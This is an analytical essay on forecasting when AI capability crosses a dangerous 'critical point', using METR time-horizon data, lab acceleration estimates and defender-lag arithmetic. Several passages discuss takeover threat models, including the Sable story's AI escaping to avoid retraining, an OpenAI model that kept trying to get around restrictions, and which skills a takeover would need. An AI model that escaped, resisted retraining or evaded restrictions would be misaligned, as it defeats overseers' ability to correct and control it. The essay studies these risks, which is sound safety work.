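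METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Suppose capability used to double every four months and a company releases a model every three months. Each model would then have been about 1.7 times as capable as the last. At twice the pace, each would be about 2.8 times as capable, or between 1.8 and 4.5 times across METR's range. A company whose progress is accelerating therefore has to release models more often to keep the steps between them the same size.

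Readers cannot check most of the evidence for METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These rights make it hard for a company to conceal bad news completely, but they don't allow other experts to redo the analysis.

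The public also learned the results late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. If capability doubles every four months, it would have almost doubled by then.

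### Reaching the critical point before release

A model may be most dangerous before it is released. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives three reasons for its strict controls on research. First, the models have not finished their safety training and reviews. Second, researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Third, training involves enormous numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

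If an unreleased model went wrong, people outside the company would face a larger step in capability than its developers. Suppose a company trains a better version every month and releases only the eighth, and capability doubles every four months. Its staff see eight steps, each multiplying capability by about 1.19, and can adjust their methods after each one. Everyone else faces a single fourfold step, and would get no notice of it if the eighth version escaped before its release.

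Keeping models internal also lengthens the defender lag. Suppose hospitals and banks need four months to turn a newly released model into working protection. If the company releases the model at once, its lead over their defences is a factor of 2. If it waits six months, the lag grows to ten months and the lead to a factor of 5.7, which is above the invented critical lead of 5 used earlier. The company's own security team might still feel safe, because it could use the model almost immediately.

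Releasing dangerous models sooner would give criminals access to them too, and a model that is unsafe inside one company is unlikely to be safer once the public can use it. Companies can instead give selected defenders early access, or share what a model finds without sharing the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Both methods depend on the company noticing what its model can do and choosing to tell someone.

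Whether companies keep their best models internal therefore matters to the gradualist reply. Barak's optimism assumes that several companies will quickly train and release models, with no dramatic difference between one and the next. He has written that a future without competition, in which companies only deploy their AI internally, would be risky. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, progress inside their laboratories could be just as smooth, but the rest of society would no longer be adapting to each new model.

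### The sixteen-hour run in the Sable story

Critics read Sable's 16-hour run on 200,000 chips as a sudden jump because it leaves the AI able and willing to escape. Barak objected that the run was too small to have this effect. He said scaling up means training a new model from scratch with more resources, whereas Sable's run is a minor addition to existing training. He did not expect such an addition to make a model suddenly misaligned unless it broke the model completely, which people would easily notice.

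Rough figures support his description of the run as small. If the company had used the same chips for three months of earlier training, 16 more hours would add only 0.7% to the total training time. With capability doubling every four months, a model on trend would improve by about 0.4% in those 16 hours.

Defenders of the book interpret the night differently. Earlier versions of Sable already thought about avoiding retraining, so the run only had to take Sable past the point where acting on that aim could succeed. Any particular 16-hour run is unlikely to cross that critical point, but if AI ever reaches it, some run has to be the one that gets it there, and the book sets its story on the night of that run. The run also uses many chips in parallel, so part of the change may come from how much thinking Sable can do at once rather than from what it has learned.

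Barak's objection therefore counts strongly against the idea that 16 hours would turn a well-aligned model into a hostile one, but it does not rule out a small step across a threshold. His more important claim is that a model with Sable's aims would have caused visible trouble long before then. One participant replied that training often looks successful when developers push a model only a little towards an imperfect goal, and goes wrong when they push harder. Barak agreed that methods can get worse with scale and wants researchers to keep measuring them for that reason, but he expected people to notice the decline. The story works only if Sable's developers either miss the early signs or see them and carry on.

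### Do frequent checkpoints make progress smooth for developers?

Developers could save a copy of a model every hour, so that consecutive copies didn't differ much. Progress would be smooth for the people inside the company only if they could test the copies as fast as training produced them.

Suppose training takes 30 days to raise a model from its predecessor's capability to four times that. Each daily checkpoint is then less than 5% more capable than the last. But if a thorough safety test takes two weeks and training continues meanwhile, the model is already 1.9 times as capable as the tested copy when the results arrive. If the developers instead paused training twice for two-week tests, each tested copy would be about 1.6 times as capable as the one before, and the run would take 58 days instead of 30. Pausing to test every daily checkpoint would add more than a year.

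Developers can run quicker automatic tests far more often, but these detect only problems that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. OpenAI's tests missed the resulting failures, which the company discovered only when a limited number of staff used the model. It suspended their access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring. When researchers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

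The episode went much as gradualists would hope, because the developers found the failures in a restricted setting and had time to respond. It also shows that a checkpoint can pass every test and still behave in a new way once people give it longer tasks and real tools. More frequent checkpoints would not have helped unless the developers had also tested them on tasks of that length.

OpenAI has since moved towards testing at more stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. *How we measure alignment* (2026) supplements the fixed tests with monitoring during training and staff use. If OpenAI does stop training when the documentation is inadequate, the steps between the models its developers understand will be smaller, but progress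 will be slower.

Some steps would remain no matter how often the company saved a copy of the model. Going from ten agents to 10,000 can greatly increase what a model achieves in an afternoon without further training. Giving a model access to the company's source code takes a few seconds and changes what it can damage. Developers could make these changes gradual too, by adding agents in stages and opening one internal system at a time, but they would have to do so deliberately because a smooth training curve doesn't make these changes gradual.

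## Can the arrival of a critical point be forecast from smooth trends?

Smooth trends can give a rough window for when a critical point will arrive, but not a date. A forecast needs a trend that continues, a score that tracks the dangerous ability, and the value of that score at which the danger begins. Fermi had all three, since the neutron reading rose predictably with each layer and he knew from theory that a ratio he calculated from the readings would reach zero at the threshold. AI forecasters have a fairly good trend, but it is doubtful that their score tracks the dangerous ability, and nobody knows the critical value.

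### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically has about four software engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of the 228 tasks that had no valid measurement. AI models attempt the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

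Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 0.5, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that METR measured horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, which gives the other rows below.

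| GPT-5's success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 30 seconds |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | About 34 hours |
| 1% | About 16 working weeks |

The top and bottom rows are rough estimates because they assume that the curve holds far from the points METR reported. A company that wants a dependable assistant cares about the top of the table, while someone worried about takeover cares about rows nearer the bottom, because even a 10% chance of success is far too high. GPT-5's 10% horizon is 3.9 doublings longer than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 10% horizon will reach a dangerous length about 16 months before the 50% horizon does, so a forecaster who waits for the 50% horizon will be that late.

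In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. These figures are roughly consistent with the o3 estimate. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and the two models' releases were 17 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 months.

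The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

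Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, that equal proportional increases in task length do not require equal improvements in AI. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that anyone extending the trend assumes, without much evidence, that the next tenfold increase will be about as hard as the last.

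### Will the trend continue?

The trend may already be changing at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

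METR suggested two possible reasons why the estimate is only 1.4 times the old pace when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If some dangerous level was two years away at the old pace, it would be about one year away at METR's main estimate, 17 months away at 1.4 times the old pace, and between 8 and 22 months away across the full range of METR's analyses.

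A forecaster also needs to know why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how large this help must be. If better algorithms and more computing power each used to contribute half of progress, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, its rate must have tripled for the overall rate to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must have sped up more than threefold. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, it must have sped up ninefold, the square of three.

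This calculation is compatible with two very different forecasts. Progress could compound if better AI speeds up research further, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. But she also points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, so AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. We can't tell from one year of data which effect is stronger, though Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

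Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own progress in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

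The two companies may really be progressing at different rates, or their indexes may weight different skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

People's choices also affect the trend. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that on 12 September, while METR was studying Anthropic's acceleration, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If companies slowed down, by choice or because governments made them, a forecast based on the past year would be wrong for a reason that could not be found in past scores.

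### From a score to a dangerous ability

Developers can predict a model's training loss much better than they can predict its abilities. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so surprises on individual tokens largely cancel out. A test of one skill uses far fewer examples and usually scores each answer only as right or wrong.

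*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, explained part of the difficulty for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.2 and each of the three wrong ones 0.1, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.3 but one of the wrong ones 0.35, so it answers incorrectly. The score drops from one to zero even though the loss on the right answer improves from 1.6 to 1.2. To predict scores, a developer therefore has to predict the probabilities that models will give to the wrong options as well as the right one. Across five families of models and 12 benchmarks, the team found that each step in converting probabilities into scores weakened the relationship between scale and performance.

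Later work has not solved the problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the result. Abilities that stay at chance for most of training, like those described earlier, are even harder to predict from smaller models.

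An index such as Epoch's avoids some of this trouble by combining many tests, so that good and bad surprises partly cancel out, as they do in the loss. The combined trend is smoother but, as with Gemini 4 Argon, can hide large changes in a single skill. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that even a steadily rising score does not measure how much better a model has become, because one point may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another.

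Time horizons also come mostly from tasks that a program can mark, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its own index.

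Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so a fixed 20-month correction to every forecast would not remove it.

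This is strong evidence that a week-long time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any week of an employee's work. It is less reassuring about danger, because some dangerous abilities are more like the benchmarks than like office work. An AI that breaks into a computer can check immediately whether it succeeded, and developers can reward that success automatically in training. Persuasion and long deceptions give much slower and less certain feedback. Time horizons may therefore be a fair guide to hacking but a poor one to the other skills a takeover would need.

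### When the critical value is unknown

Even a perfect score and a perfectly steady trend leave out the level at which the danger begins. If that level could be anywhere within a range whose top is F times its bottom, and the score doubles every T months, the arrival date is uncertain by

T × log₂ F months

A tenfold range in time horizon is 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at a doubling time of four months and 23 months at seven. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses a similar calculation to support forecasting, since a tenfold error in measuring horizons would change arrival dates by only about two years. That error is small for someone choosing a career but large for a government deciding whether to stop a training run this month.

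Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the window. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, and the critical point comes when it reaches somewhere between 160 and 1,600 hours. Those limits are arbitrary, and a takeover may not depend on task length at all. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 160 hours in July 2027 and 1,600 hours around September 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the dates would be January 2028 and December 2029. Across both growth rates, the window is nearly two and a half years long.

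If progress accelerates, such a window becomes narrower and arrives sooner. If horizons doubled every two months, they would pass through the same tenfold range in less than seven months. Forecasts would miss the date by less, but people would have less time to use them.

The critical value also moves as defences change. In the earlier notation, C is the capability of AI systems and D is the capability they would need to overcome the defences. If C doubles every T months and D doubles every U months, then C reaches D after

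log₂(D₀ / C₀) / (1/T − 1/U) months

where C₀ and D₀ are the values at the start. The table assumes that D starts at eight times C and that C doubles every four months. The last column gives the width of the window if the starting value of D is uncertain by a factor of ten.

| What happens to D | Months until C reaches D | Width of the window in months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 9 | 10 |
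| Stays the same | 12 | 13 |
| Doubles every 8 months | 24 | 27 |
| Doubles every 5 months | 60 | 66 |
| Doubles every 4 months | Never | – |

Good defences therefore delay the critical point and make it harder to predict. When the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, a small error in either one can change the forecast by years. Cutting U from eight months to five postpones the crossing by three years, and cutting it to four prevents the crossing. Several organisations regularly estimate how fast AI capability grows, but there is no comparable measurement of D. Anyone who forecasts the critical point from capability alone assumes, usually without saying so, that defences will not improve.

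### How earlier forecasts turned out

Before forecasters could extrapolate time horizons, they relied more on judgement and often expected much slower progress than occurred. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer, but both had thought it unlikely, so this one result does little to settle their argument about sudden progress.

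Other forecasters were off by more. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert expected the gold medal in 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record on other questions, expected it in 2035.

Forecasts based on measured trends have done better, although some have been too high and others too low. The table compares three of them with the results. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. A commenter under tdo's posts checked those predictions against GPT-5's scores. Cotra made her forecast in January 2026 and revisited it in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

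| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | If the trend continued, AI agents able to do a wide range of week-long tasks between 2027 and 2029 | A 50% horizon of about a week by November 2026, with weak results on judgement |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 | About 40 hours by November |

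Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her forecast in case the recent faster growth was real. Seven weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. With a doubling time of four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than 14 months, so the uncertainty about where AI stood in March spanned more time than her forecast covered.

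*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, by predicting too much progress. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, so by August AI had made roughly half of the expected progress. In another early 2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year at the time of the forecast. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is the same rate, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

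These forecasts all predicted scores that people could check within months, not critical points. AISI came closer to forecasting a threshold when it expected its hardest simulated network to remain unbeaten for longer. AISI was wrong, even though it had unusually good data on partial progress.

Long-range forecasts disagree far more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Six months later, Cotra discussed an extrapolation that reached superintelligence within a year.

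The milestones differ, which explains some of the gap. To outperform professionals in all of the hundreds of occupations, AI has to master even the hardest one, whereas a takeover might need only a few of those abilities. Even someone who accepts the panel's answer could therefore expect a critical point decades before 2047. The panel also answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the 2022 tournament is a reason to treat the panel's late dates with caution.

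### Acting on a window

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a threshold can be useful even when nobody can predict when it will be crossed. As Cotra describes it, one threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. This threshold should be much easier to locate than a critical point, because Anthropic chose the measure and the value and has the data.

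METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, still did not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already done so. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The trend was a reliable warning that Anthropic was in the range where its own rules might apply, but it was not enough to identify the month. Anthropic could act without knowing the month only because the rule also covered expected progress.

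People preparing defences can use a window in the same way. The illustrative window above runs from 8 to 37 months after November 2026. If the critical point were equally likely to come in any of those months, a 12-month security project that started at once would have an 86% chance of finishing in time. Waiting a year for better evidence would reduce that to 45%. A law that takes three years to pass and enforce would have a 3% chance, even if legislators started at once. Legislators would do better to write a short emergency law now, or to give an agency powers it could use within weeks.

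A window is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to train or release a particular model. If the developer finished a new model every month, 29 of its models would fall inside this window. The trend would give the developer hardly any reason to suspect one of them more than another, so it would have to test each model as if it might be the first past the critical point.
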